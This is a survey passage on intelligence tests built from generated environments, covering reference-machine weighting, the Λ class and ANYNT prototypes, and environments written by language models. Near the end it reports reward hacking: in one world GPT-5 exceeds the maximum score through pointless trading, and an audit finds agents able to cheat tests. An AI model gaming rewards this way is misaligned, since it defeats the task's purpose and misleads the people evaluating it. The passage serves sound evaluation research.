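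All these machines are contrived, and the AIQ ranking survived small changes to BF. Leike and Hutter agree that their machines are unnatural, but there is no accepted definition of a natural one. A tester could require short interpreters between the chosen machine and a standard one, but would first have to choose the standard. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to avoid that choice by weighting machines by how easily other machines simulate them. The attempt failed because no stable set of weights exists.

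Even an ordinary reference machine can leave out most of what matters to people or animals. Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and colleagues argue in *On more realistic environment distributions for defining, evaluating and developing intelligence* (2011) that on most reference machines, environments containing other agents have almost zero probability, so using the universal distribution might be like evaluating agents for life on Mars. They also don't want to hand-pick human-like worlds, because the test would then depend on human experience and be useless for measuring intelligence far above the human level.

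They propose giving more weight to environments containing agents that have done well among other agents. They note that some universal machine might assign roughly these weights, but that finding it would be about as hard as defining the weights directly.

### When every agent gets the same score

Equal weights might seem fairer. But under certain conditions they give every agent exactly the same score, as Hibbard proves in a version of the No Free Lunch theorem, a result about search methods by David Wolpert and William Macready. Hibbard's version makes these assumptions:

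- The environments are deterministic finite-state machines with finite sets of actions, observations and rewards.
- An environment never returns to a state it has already been in.
- The test has no more cycles than the environment has states.
- Environments with the same number of states have equal weight and value each cycle's reward in the same way.

Every agent's score is then the plain average of the possible rewards. Changing only the reward for one state and action in the table gives another machine in the class with the same weight. Because no state comes up twice, the agent can't have encountered the changed reward earlier, so it is equally likely to reach that state and take that action in both machines. Across the whole class, each possible reward is therefore equally likely in every cycle, regardless of what the agent does.

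Suppose an environment moves from state 1 to state 2 and then stops, and each of two buttons, a and b, earns a reward of 0 or 1 in each state. There are 16 such environments. Button a earns 1 in state 1 in eight of them. Among those eight, each button earns 1 in state 2 in four, so the first reward doesn't help the agent predict the second.

The result changes if states can repeat. An environment with one state and two buttons that earn 0 or 1 has four versions. Over 100 cycles, an agent that tries the second button only if the first earns nothing averages 74.75 points across the four, while one that presses at random averages 50. Small finite-state machines can therefore still work as a test when they are weighted equally.

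Hibbard defends the assumption that states never repeat by appealing to the second law of thermodynamics, since the physical world never returns to exactly the same state. People still learn, because similar situations tend to have similar results. Giving every way of filling in the table equal weight removes that tendency. A useful test has to give more weight to environments in which the past helps predict the future.

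Weighting environments by their Kolmogorov complexity makes a test depend too much on the choice of machine. Hibbard suggests writing the environments in an ordinary numerical programming language, with minimum and maximum program lengths and a fixed amount of memory. Short programs that calculate with numbers usually respond to similar actions in similar ways. Hibbard accepts that this biases the test toward environments that resemble the physical world.

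### What a larger class can repair

A larger class of environments raises the upper limit of what a test can measure, but restricting the class to finite-state machines may not exclude any world an agent could live in. Hibbard cites the physicist Seth Lloyd's estimate that the universe contains at most 10⁹⁰ bits of information, which would make the universe itself a finite-state machine. In practice, the test is limited by how large a machine the tester can describe and run.

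Adding other kinds of environment also reduces a specialist's advantage, if they get enough weight. If a built-in map adds 20 points on grids and nothing elsewhere, it adds 2 points to the overall score when grids make up a tenth of the test. Each new instruction in the grammar shortens the descriptions of regular worlds, although only a universal language covers every pattern.

Enlarging the class never removes the need to choose weights for its environments. Leike and Hutter prove that in the class of all computable environments, no agent matches or beats another in every environment and does strictly better in at least one. If a rival beats an agent in one environment, they construct another where, once the two first choose differently, the agent gets the top reward forever and the rival gets nothing. Because this environment needs only finitely many states, many restricted classes have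 the same problem.

A tester can make the scores of learners like AIXI depend less on the reference machine by excluding environments with irreversible mistakes, but the test then can't show whether an agent avoids such mistakes. In ergodic Markov decision processes, an agent can always recover from its mistakes. Leike and Hutter note that a learner like AIXI, if it looks far enough ahead, eventually does as well in these environments as an agent that knew the environment from the start, even if its initial assumptions were poor. In a long enough test, it would therefore score close to the maximum under any weighting of these environments.

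## Can a controlled world contain universal behaviour?

In 2010, Hernández-Orallo proposed a compromise between universal and restricted classes. His Λ class fixes the rules of a small world, so that every environment in the class should be valid, and uses universal programs to control the moving objects. The alternative is to generate unrestricted programs and discard the unsuitable ones. In *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone*, Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues say that this would take a great deal of computation or even be incomputable. They also warn that building the required properties into the class can easily make it lose universality.

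### The world and its objects

The space of a Λ environment consists of cells connected by arrows, each labelled with an action. Every cell has one outgoing arrow for each action, so no action is illegal. At least one of these arrows leads back to the same cell, so an object can stay where it is, and at least one leads elsewhere. Every cell must also be reachable from every other.

Besides the tested agent, the cells can hold any number of objects. Each object has a program that receives the current observation and returns an action, so objects can react to the agent and to one another. The programs are Markov algorithms with two extra symbols, one for storing a string and one for retrieving it. Insa Cabrera explains that the objects would have no memory without these symbols. This memory also makes universal behaviour possible in a space with finitely many cells. An object could, for example,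 count the cycles and move only when the number is prime. Hernández-Orallo showed that this class of environments can also express noughts and crosses.

Two special objects, Good and Evil, distribute the rewards. They run the same program, and only the tested agent can tell them apart, because all other objects see them as the same symbol. Both start in random cells and can never share one. If both try to enter the same cell, a coin toss decides which moves. They may make several moves in one cycle, so that an agent can't collect most of the rewards just by following Good.

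Each cycle goes like this:

1. Good sets the reward in its cell to a positive value of at most 1/2, and Evil sets the reward in its cell to a negative value of at least −1/2. If the tested agent is in the same cell, the value is 0.
2. The agent and the objects move simultaneously.
3. The agent collects the reward in its new cell, which then drops to 0.
4. The rewards in all other cells halve.

Good and Evil leave trails of rewards that halve each cycle, so a reward of 1/2 is worth 1/4 one cycle later and 1/8 after two. The agent sees where Good and Evil are, but not the rewards in the cells. Its score is its average reward per cycle.

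### Two cells

The smallest Λ environment has two cells and two actions, staying and crossing to the other cell. In the simplest versions, Good and Evil either always stay or always cross, and their rewards are always 1/2 and −1/2. The agent's best strategy depends on where it starts:

| Good and Evil | Agent starts with Evil | Agent starts with Good |
|---|---|---|
| Always stay | Cross once for 1/2, then stay | Stay, for a total of 0 |
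| Always cross | Cross every cycle, for 1/2 each time | Stay once, then cross every cycle, for 1/2 each time |

If Good and Evil always cross, a capable agent keeps moving into the cell that Good is leaving. An agent that crosses every cycle without looking earns 1/2 per cycle if it starts with Evil and −1/2 per cycle if it starts with Good.

If Good and Evil never move, the agent alternately gains and loses 1/2 with each crossing. Every agent's total stays between −1/2 and 1/2, so its average approaches 0 over a long test. The agent can always change its total by crossing, which makes the environment reward-sensitive, but the environment can hardly separate good agents from bad ones.

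### Why random agents should score zero

The class is balanced because every starting arrangement has an equally likely counterpart in which Good and Evil have swapped places. The other objects react identically to Good and Evil, so if the agent makes the same moves in both arrangements, all the objects do too. Each reward in one arrangement then has the opposite sign in the other. A random agent ignores its observations, so it is equally likely to make any given sequence of moves in either arrangement, and its expected total reward is 0.

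Insa Cabrera made Good and Evil behave differently from each other in a space of four cells, with Evil moving at random. A random agent averaged about −0.09 when Good always stayed in one cell and about 0.05 when Good always tried to change cells. In this version, agents in the same cell shared its reward. The random agent could collect from a motionless Good only by joining it and taking half the reward, but it often found Evil's rewards after Evil had left, so it didn't share them with Evil.

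Reward sensitivity depends on the connections between cells and on the trails. The agent can always reach any cell, so a wrong move never shuts it out of part of the space. Good and Evil keep leaving rewards of opposite sign in different cells, and halving never reduces a reward to exactly 0, so at almost any point the agent can collect more reward on some routes than on others. This is only a sketch of the argument, and Insa Cabrera refers to a longer report by Hernández-Orallo for proofs of both properties.

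The differences may be tiny, though, if Good's trail has mostly faded by the time the agent arrives.

### A ring in which the start decides everything

Insa Cabrera uses a ring of cells to show how much can depend on the starting position. In a three-cell version, every object can stay or step one cell clockwise. Good and Evil both stay put except when the agent is in the same cell as one of them, and then both step.

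Suppose Evil starts one cell ahead of the agent, and Good starts one cell ahead of Evil. If the agent steps, it joins Evil. In the next cycle Good and Evil both step, so the agent either moves along with Evil or drops one cell behind it again. The agent can therefore never share a cell with Good. If Good and Evil swap starting positions, it can never share a cell with Evil.

With rewards of 1/2 and −1/2, the long-run averages are:

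| Agent | Evil one step ahead | Good one step ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Always stays | 0 | 0 |
| Always steps | 1/2 | −1/2 |
| Acts at random | 0 | 0 |
| Best possible | 1/2 | 1/4 |

The agent does better when it can only meet Evil, because by walking round with Evil it always enters the cell Good has just left. When Good is ahead, the agent has to step onto Good's cell, wait for a cycle, and step again.

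The ring satisfies both conditions, since random behaviour averages 0 and the agent's choices always matter. But an agent that always steps gets either a very good or a very bad score, depending on a random placement. The problem would be worse without trails, when the agent is rewarded only for being in the same cell as Good or Evil. Even a random agent would then average half of Good's reward from one start and half of Evil's from the other, so the environment would be balanced only on average over its starting positions.

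The remedy is to swap Good and Evil after a random number of cycles, redrawn after each swap. The number is random because a fixed interval might coincide with a pattern in the objects' behaviour. In the ring, an agent that always steps now alternates between gains and losses, while one that notices which object is ahead can adapt. Swaps also improve the two-cell environment in which nothing moves, because each swap gives an attentive agent another chance to earn 1/2.

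However, swaps lower the scores of agents that have to find Good again each time. Insa Cabrera's "observer" agent moves to Good if Good is in a neighbouring cell, and otherwise wanders while avoiding Evil. In a hand-made space of ten cells, relocating Good and Evil lowered its average score from 0.76 to 0.67.

Insa Cabrera also suggests not scoring the first cycles, because a program may make arbitrary moves before it settles into a pattern.

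### Random rules for the space

The generator still has to produce a space and a program for each object, and here invalid draws return. Hernández-Orallo used Markov algorithms for the space as well, because a grammar that isn't universal would make large, regular spaces far too complex. Three rules adapted from Insa Cabrera's example produce a ring of five cells:

1. `S` → `+r`
2. `Ω` → (nothing), then stop
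3. (nothing) → `SSSSSΩ`

The run starts with an empty string, so only rule 3 applies, and it writes `SSSSSΩ`. Rule 1 then turns each `S` into `+r`, which means action r leads one cell forward. Rule 2 then deletes the `Ω` and ends the run, leaving `+r+r+r+r+r`. Any action that isn't in the string keeps an object in its cell.

Small changes can break this. If rules 2 and 3 are swapped, the run never ends, because a rule with an empty left side always applies. If rule 1 writes only `+`, the space has no arrows between cells. Six `S`s with `+rr`, which leads two cells forward, produce two separate rings of three cells.

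Insa Cabrera therefore proposes running random rules for a limited number of iterations, deleting repeated plus signs and invalid symbols, and checking whether the remaining string describes a valid space. The class was meant to avoid this kind of filtering, but the check is now easy because a computer can quickly determine whether every cell in a finite graph can be reached from every other. However, the limit excludes spaces whose rules need more iterations.

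The objects' programs tolerate errors better. After each run, the environment deletes every symbol that isn't an action. An ordinary object then performs the last remaining action, while Good and Evil perform all of them in order, so even a mostly meaningless string can produce a legal move. If a program exceeds the tester's time limit, the object can stay where it is without breaking the environment. These rules make valid environments easy to produce, but not informative ones, as the two-cell world with a motionless Good and Evil shows.

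Adding up the lengths of the objects' programs overstates complexity when the objects are similar, because a hundred of them would count as about a hundred times as complex as one. Insa Cabrera suggests adding a bit to each rule so that objects can refer to one another's rules. Using a single program for all the objects would also avoid the double counting, but he notes that it would lead back to the general, impractical solution.

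### The prototypes

ANYNT, a Spanish research project led by Hernández-Orallo, built several prototypes based on the Λ class, but none used universal programs for the objects. In Insa Cabrera's first version, Good and Evil mostly moved at random, and later versions gave them a fixed sequence of actions to repeat.

The prototypes also replaced the Markov rules for the space with randomly drawn arrows. With many actions, this nearly always produces a space in which every cell can be reached from every other. Insa Cabrera found only three exceptions among 2,000 random spaces with ten cells and ten actions in which no cell was cut off from the rest. With ten cells and only two random arrows from each, a given cell has about a 15% chance of being unreachable from the others, so the generator would have to redraw often. Random arrows also make large, regular spaces very rare, a problem the universal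 rules were supposed to prevent.

Random agents scored close to zero in these spaces, as intended. The observer averaged about 0.85 in spaces with ten cells and ten actions. Its score fell when Good and Evil could make several moves per cycle. In one eight-cell space, it dropped from 0.74 with one move to 0.47 with two and 0.40 with four, while the random agent stayed at zero.

Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2011), in *Evaluating a reinforcement learning algorithm with a general intelligence test*, compared Q-learning with three simpler agents. The follower, like the observer, moves to Good if it can see it in a neighbouring cell. The oracle has an unfair advantage because it knows where Good will be in the next cycle. In one eight-cell environment, in which Good and Evil repeated a sequence of nine actions, the averages after 10,000 cycles were:

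| Agent | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Random | About 0 |
| Follower | Close to 0.5 |
| Q-learning | About 0.625 |
| Oracle | About 0.83 |

Q-learning also overtook the follower on average across 100 environments with three cells and 100 with nine, although it learnt more slowly in the larger spaces. The follower has a fixed rule, so Q-learning's lead shows that the environments contained patterns worth learning.

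Insa-Cabrera and colleagues then compared the scores with an estimate of each environment's complexity, using spaces of three, six and nine cells. To get this estimate, they compressed a description of the space and the movement sequence with an ordinary compression program, then multiplied the compressed length by the length of the sequence. Q-learning did clearly worse in more complex environments, while the other three agents, which don't learn, were barely affected. One would expect this if the measure reflects how hard a pattern is to learn.

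### Humans against Q-learning

The ANYNT researchers wanted a test that could measure humans and machines on the same scale. In *Comparing humans and AI agents*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) gave the same environments to Q-learning and to 20 doctoral students, researchers and teachers from a university department. Each person took a test of seven exercises, with three cells in the first and nine in the last. Each exercise lasted from 20 to 80 cycles, and the researchers expected the full 350 cycles to take about 20 minutes.

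Good and Evil repeated a random sequence of actions whose average length equalled the number of cells. In this version, called Λone, they left no trails. After each move, the environment deleted all rewards except those in the cells where Good and Evil now stood. People saw coloured squares and neutral symbols, and had to work out which symbol stood for Good.

| | Humans | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
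| Average reward | 0.237 | 0.259 |
| Standard deviation | 0.150 | 0.122 |
| Correlation between complexity and reward | −0.257 | −0.444 |

The difference between the averages was not statistically significant (P = 0.506). The sample was small, but a rough 95% interval calculated from the published test statistic runs from a human deficit of 0.09 to a human lead of 0.05. The experiment could therefore have missed a slight human advantage, but not a large one.

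Insa-Cabrera and colleagues do not consider Q-learning very intelligent, so they concluded that the test had failed to capture the real difference. They had chosen Q-learning's settings by trying 400 combinations on environments of this kind, which gave it an advantage. They considered harder environments and longer exercises but were not sure these would help. People already found some of the more complex patterns very difficult, and Q-learning usually benefits from extra time because it needs many cycles to learn.

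In their later description of Λone, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues add that the environments were simple enough for Q-learning to represent their states in a table. There was no noise, and Good and Evil didn't react to anything. The exercises were also independent, so people had little chance to apply what they had learnt from one to the next, which they are normally good at.

The experiment didn't vary these factors separately, so it can't show which mattered most. It also provides little evidence about the full Λ class, because the prototype lacked the universal, reactive programs that the compromise was meant to include.

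The researchers placed much of the blame on the distribution of environments, arguing that even complex environments drawn from a universal distribution rarely involve rich interaction. In *Turing Tests with Turing Machines*, Hernández-Orallo, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues add that human intelligence developed among agents of similar or lower intelligence, which a universal distribution almost never produces.

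### Worlds full of other agents

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed in 2011 to fill environments with capable agents. They cite research in which chimpanzees and human children were similarly good at dealing with space, quantities and causes, but the children were better at dealing with other individuals. If the same holds more generally, a test without other agents misses much of what distinguishes humans.

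The proposed Darwin-Wallace distribution is named after the two naturalists who discovered natural selection. It draws a multi-agent world from one universal distribution and fills it with agents drawn from another. At first, hardly any of these agents do anything clever. If a competent agent takes 100 bits to describe, the chance of drawing five particular agents of that length is $2^{-500}$.

The agents then interact, and those that earn little reward are more likely to die. For an agent with an average reward of *R*, one possible chance of dying in each cycle is

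$$d(R) = \frac{\delta\,(1 - R)}{2} + \epsilon$$

where δ and ε are small constants. With δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, an agent that averages 1 has a 1% chance of dying in each cycle, one that averages 0 has a 6% chance, and one that averages −1 has an 11% chance. Newly drawn agents replace the dead ones.

Now and then, the whole world is also replaced, while the agents remain. This favours agents that cope well with other agents in general over those that have specialised in one world. After *i* cycles, the probability of a world μ containing the agents $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_m$ is

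$$p_i(\mu, \pi_1, \dots, \pi_m) = p(\mu) \times q_i(\pi_1) \times \dots \times q_i(\pi_m)$$

Here $p(\mu)$ is the universal probability of the world, and $q_i(\pi)$ is the probability of finding the agent π after *i* cycles of selection. Sophisticated agents become more likely as *i* increases.

Unlike biological evolution, this process has no inheritance or mutation. Every improvement has to be drawn as a complete new agent, and an agent that takes 100 bits to describe appears about once in $2^{100}$ draws. Selection can preserve such an agent but can't make it appear sooner. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues agree that the distribution is uncomputable or intractable, and don't suggest generating environments this way.

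Their practical alternative is to build the tests in stages. The tester puts agents into various shared worlds, removes those with the worst scores and adds new ones. Agents that reach a certain level then become part of the environments that test for the next level. The new agents can come from AI research, so the tester doesn't have to wait for random generation to produce a capable one.

But adding capable agents can upset an environment's balance. When Insa Cabrera put the random agent and the observer into the same eight-cell spaces, the observer took many of the positive rewards, and the random agent's average fell from about 0 to −0.09. The observer also scored lower than it did alone, 0.72 instead of 0.78, because it sometimes had to share a reward. An agent's score depends partly on which other agents are present, so Hernández-Orallo and colleagues note that the definitions of balance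 and reward sensitivity would need extending to environments with several agents.

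## Does it help to have a language model write the programs?

A language model is much better than a random generator at writing programs that run, but those programs don't always test what their designers intended. It was trained on vast amounts of code that people wrote for a purpose, so its programs tend to look purposeful. The programming language, usually Python, is still Turing-complete.

*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) trained a simulated robot in environments that a language model wrote. The model proposed a task in words, such as crossing a bridge with moving segments, then wrote Python functions that built the world, updated it after each action and calculated the reward. If the code didn't compile, the model received the error message and could try again, up to five times. A further check compared each task with similar earlier ones and discarded it if it added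 nothing interesting. In one short run, the robot learnt 16 tasks and failed at 6, and the check rejected one.

Faldor and colleagues point out that a system in which a language model writes Python code could in principle create any computable environment, because Python is Turing-complete. Their own system was limited to the environments it could build in one physics simulator.

### What replaces the coin flips

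A BF generator draws each symbol without regard to the others. A language model draws each token, a word or fragment of a word, with a probability that depends on all the text before it:

$$P(t_1 t_2 \dots t_n) = P(t_1)\,P(t_2 \mid t_1) \cdots P(t_n \mid t_1 \dots t_{n-1})$$

After an opening bracket, a closing one soon becomes likely, and a variable defined in one line tends to reappear in later ones.

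When a language model writes the programs, long programs are not necessarily rare. A 1,000-token program whose tokens each have a probability of 99% has a total probability of about one in 23,000. A ten-token program whose tokens each have a probability of one in 1,000 has a total probability of one in $10^{30}$. If a program with probability $2^{-l}$ counts as *l* bits long, the first program is about 15 bits long and the second about 100. The language model in effect becomes a reference machine on which ordinary human code is short.

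A language model can in principle write any program, because it gives every possible token at least a tiny probability. In practice, a limit on output length leaves only finitely many programs. Many systems also never pick very unlikely tokens, and prompts usually specify one kind of world.

### From a theme to a test

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *AutoEnv*, started from 100 short themes, all drafted by a language model. In one of them, the agent is trapped in a dream and moves through coloured doors between strange rooms, looking for a portal that will wake it up. Each theme went through five steps:

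1. **Description.** A language model expands the theme into goals, rules and rewards, and then into a structured specification.
2. **Code.** A coding agent, which is a language model that can run and edit programs, writes the environment. It also writes a level generator and a validator that checks levels and estimates the highest possible reward. It can make up to 40 rounds of repairs.
3. **Execution test.** A simple agent plays for a short time. Worlds that crash or hang are out.
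4. **Solvability test.** The generator makes up to 15 levels, and the validator checks, for example, whether the agent can reach the goal. Worlds without valid levels are out.
5. **Score check.** Two language models of different strength, GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, play the levels. If the weaker one consistently earns more, the researchers treat the rewards as close to random and discard the world.

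Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the worlds, at an average cost of $4.12 each.

| Stage | Worlds left |
|---|---|
| Themes | 100 |
| After the execution test | 90 |
| After the solvability test | 87 |
| After the score check | 65 |
| After a final selection by the researchers | 36 |

The score check removed more worlds than the two earlier tests combined. In the final selection, the researchers looked for a variety of rules and dropped worlds that were too easy or too hard.

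A person had reviewed 25 of the themes and asked the language model to make them more precise. Of these, 20 passed all the checks, compared with 45 of the other 75. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the review, but with so few themes it could be due to chance. Reviewed themes can still contain contradictions. The revised dream theme gives every room one to three doors, but ends the game when the agent enters a room with no exits.

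The scores below are percentages of the validator's estimated maximum. All of these models are now more than a year old.

| Model | Year | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2025 | 48.7 |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 46.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2025 | 40.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2025 | 39.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2025 | 34.0 |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 31.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2024 | 12.0 |

The average scores separate the models well, but scores in some individual worlds don't. In DangerDetection, all seven models scored between 6.7% and 10%. The score check tests only for a reversed ranking, so a world where all the models tie can pass. Some worlds with reversed rankings passed too. In PatternCompletion, GPT-4o mini scored 41%, well above DeepSeek-V3.1 at 24% and GPT-5 at 22%.

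The check is also partly circular. It removes worlds in which GPT-4o mini beats DeepSeek-V3.1, so the remaining worlds will tend to exaggerate the gap between the two models.

### A thousand games, 126 survivors

In *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games*, Verma, Huang and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's o1 write 1,000 two-player games. They set a stricter condition, keeping a game only if one trained agent could reliably beat another at it. They reasoned that writing a game's rules is easier than playing it well, so a model can produce tests that it can't pass itself.

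Before that last step, the researchers removed games with huge numbers of possible moves, games whose code crashed, and games that ran for too long. They trained an agent on each remaining game by having it play against itself, and saved four versions of it during training. If no version won more than 80% of its matches against another, they dropped the game. Otherwise, the losing version from the most uneven pair became the language models' opponent.

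Only 126 games survived the filters. Verma and colleagues don't report how many each filter removed, but the mix of games changed. Combat games fell from about 31% to 9%, which they suggest is probably because their winning conditions are harder to describe and program. Number games, which are easy to program, rose from 20% to 37%.

The last filter may be weaker than it looks. Verma and colleagues report comparing the agents "across six matches", which could mean six matches per pair or the six possible pairs among four versions. If each pair played only six matches, a game decided by coin tosses would pass about 77% of the time, because that is how often at least one pair would finish 5–1 or 6–0 by luck.

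Some surviving environments also appear to have a trivial solution. In the researchers' summary of Power Match, each player picks a base and an exponent from 1 to 9, the higher result wins, and ties go to the second player. The best choice is always 9⁹, and a second player who picks 9⁹ can't lose a round. The game is a more polished version of the BF programs in which an agent only has to find one good action.

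The language models played 30 games against each opponent. Those without extended reasoning, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, won 7% to 10% of their games. The reasoning models won more, with o3-mini at 31%, DeepSeek-R1 at 33% and o1 at 36%. All these models date from 2024 or early 2025.

A better generator helped considerably. The same pipeline kept only 10 of the 1,000 games that GPT-4o wrote. Verma and colleagues expect future models to write harder games, so testers could replace the set once models have mastered it.

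The 12.6% survival rate of o1's games isn't comparable to the one in seven estimated for random BF programs, even though the two figures are close. The BF estimate excludes only programs that fail to respond or that match a few patterns of useless rewards, and it doesn't require that a trained agent beat another one in the programs that remain. AutoEnv's 65% isn't comparable to the BF estimate either, because its coding agents could repair their programs, which random generators can't do.

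A fair comparison between random programs and programs written by a language model needs the same programming language and the same filters for both. *Ludax* (2025) meets this standard, comparing 100 board games drawn at random with 100 written by a language model. But its game language can express only board games, and the random draws follow that language's grammar, so we can infer little from the comparison about random programs in a Turing-complete language.

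### Programs that run but don't work

Python programs can run forever, and no filter can identify exactly those that do, so designers still need timeouts. Verma and colleagues found in early experiments that faulty win checks often produced endless games, so they removed any game that took more than 100 moves or an hour and a half. *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks* (2026), which chains small environments into larger ones, rejects a new link if it runs for more than two seconds. According to the survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), many projects that generate software environments also filter out crashes and timeouts.

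In *Agent World Model*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write 1,000 simulated services, such as shops and travel sites, with ten tasks for each. An agent acts by calling tools that read or change a database. The average environment has nearly 2,000 lines of code. About 87% of the environment programs ran successfully, and error messages were usually enough to repair the rest, but faults that don't stop a program are harder to find.

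Wang and colleagues then had two language models look for bugs in 100 of the environments. One found bugs in 74% and the other in 83%. Many of these bugs affected only unusual inputs, but bugs made 11.5% to 14% of the tasks impossible. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote environments for the same pipeline, 99% of its programs ran, yet 89% of its environments contained bugs. So passing an execution test is weak evidence that a program is correct.

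Impossible tasks also make a test look harder than it is. Wang and colleagues cite the many unsolved tasks as evidence that their tasks are challenging. From their figures, about 32% of the tasks were solved by neither GPT-5.1 nor Claude Sonnet 4.5. If bugs block 11.5% to 14% of all tasks, they may account for more than a third of these shared failures.

Their remedy is to have a language model judge each attempt from the agent's actions and the changes in the database. The judge can attribute a failure to the environment instead of the agent, although in the published formula the agent's reward is zero either way. Despite the bugs, training on about half of the environments raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score on a separate test of tool use from 54 to 66.

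The problem can be much worse without careful checking. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026), agents could complete only 48.6% of the tasks on unchecked websites written by a language model. Simple rules caught structural errors but missed faults in the workflow. *Envs-FORGE* (2026) has the model write a solution along with each task, and keeps the task only if that solution earns the full reward. A passing solution shows that the task is possible, but the reward may still not match the instructions, because the same misunderstanding could affect both the solution and the tests.

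Another danger is that an agent can earn reward in ways the designer didn't intend. In InterDimension, an AutoEnv world, the agent's goal is to make as much profit as possible by trading between three currencies. The program adds every gain to the reward but never subtracts a loss. An agent that gains 10 and loses 10, twenty times in a row, earns a profit reward of 200 but ends up no richer. GPT-5 scored 139% of the supposed maximum in this world, while the next best model scored 54%.

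Zhang and colleagues say that the validator's estimate was too cautious and that the environment has no bug. An overly cautious estimate explains how a score can exceed 100%, but the environment still rewards pointless trading more than making a profit, which is the goal of the task.

Even a separate check for success can be wrong. Faldor and colleagues had their language model write one for each task, and the results of these checks matched human observers' judgments 72.7% of the time.

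Human-written tests have such faults too. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) cites an audit in which agents could cheat the tests in 323 of 1,968 command-line tasks. It also cites an OpenAI audit of 138 hard programming tasks based on real software projects, which found that the tests for at least 59.4% of the tasks rejected correct solutions. Developers now look for these problems before and during training. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on a language model, describes auditing agents' attempts and using adversarial testing to make rewards more reliable.

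### Variations on familiar games

Eight of the ten surviving GPT-4o games were close variants of noughts and crosses, despite instructions to avoid that game. The instructions for writing the code used noughts and crosses as their example, which may have helped such games run correctly and pass the filters. *CreativeGame* (2026) similarly reports that a model asked for a creative game in a single step often produces a basic shooter or a clone of Pong.

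The games by o1 are more varied, but some are old games under new names. In Light Out Duel, players take turns switching off one light or two adjacent lights in a row of seven, and whoever switches off the last one wins. This is Kayles, which is more than a century old. The first player can always win by switching off the middle light and then mirroring the opponent's moves. An agent trained on text about Kayles may reproduce this strategy without working it out.

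Verma and colleagues checked for copying by comparing the code of different generated games and found only modest overlap. This comparison can't show whether a game already existed elsewhere.

*ScriptDoctor* (2025) raises the same suspicion about games written by language models in general, since the models' training data contains so many small games. Faldor and colleagues can't rule it out for their robot tasks, but they found no matching environments online and argue that familiar ones would still be useful for training. That argument is reasonable for a training set, but familiarity is a more serious flaw in a test of how agents handle new situations.

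Some researchers deliberately start from familiar games. *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games* (2025) recommends changing the rules, goals or number of players in popular games, which takes less work than inventing new ones. In *AI GameStore* (2026), Ying, Truong and colleagues, including Hernández-Orallo, go further and define their target as all the games that people might design for one another. They object that a universal distribution gives most of its weight to games that nobody would build or enjoy, and that fully automatic generation can produce tasks without meaningful structure.

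The pipeline selected 100 popular games from about 7,500 app store listings, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a simplified version of each. After automated tests, a person played each game and requested changes over an average of 4.7 rounds. The whole process took about half an hour per game.

People and seven language models from 2025 then played each game for two minutes, with the game paused while the models chose their moves. The best model averaged 8.5% of the typical human score. This is a geometric average, so it is pulled down sharply by the 30% to 40% of games in which the models made almost no progress. For example, a model that scored 30% of the human level in 65 games and the minimum of 1% in the other 35 would have a geometric average of 9%, compared with an ordinary average of 20%.

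Human review makes it more likely that a game works and means something to people. It also brings back the designer's influence, which a universal class was supposed to reduce.

### Does a test favour the model that wrote it?

In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) found that language models each ranked themselves first in machine translation when they wrote the test texts and also judged the translations. Both the texts and the judging contributed to this bias. More varied texts reduced it but didn't remove it. *Silencer* (2025) reports a similar bias in mathematics and language tasks.

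The evidence from generated environments is less clear:

| Test | Author of the programs | Score of the author or a close relative | Best score by another developer's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verma and colleagues' games | o1 | o1: 36% | DeepSeek-R1: 33% |
| AutoEnv | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4: 41% | o3: 49% |
| Agent World Model | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1: 36% | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 63% |

Only o1 came first in its own test, and its lead was within the margin of error. In the third test, GPT-5.1 sometimes did not follow its instructions, which may have lowered its score.

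These results don't rule out a bias, because a model that comes second in worlds it wrote might have come fourth in worlds written by another model. Measuring the bias would require several models to write environments and then play in all of them. One reason to expect a smaller bias than in translation is that code calculates the reward in the first two tests, so no model judges the answers. In Agent World Model, however, GPT-5 both wrote the environments and served as the judge in training.
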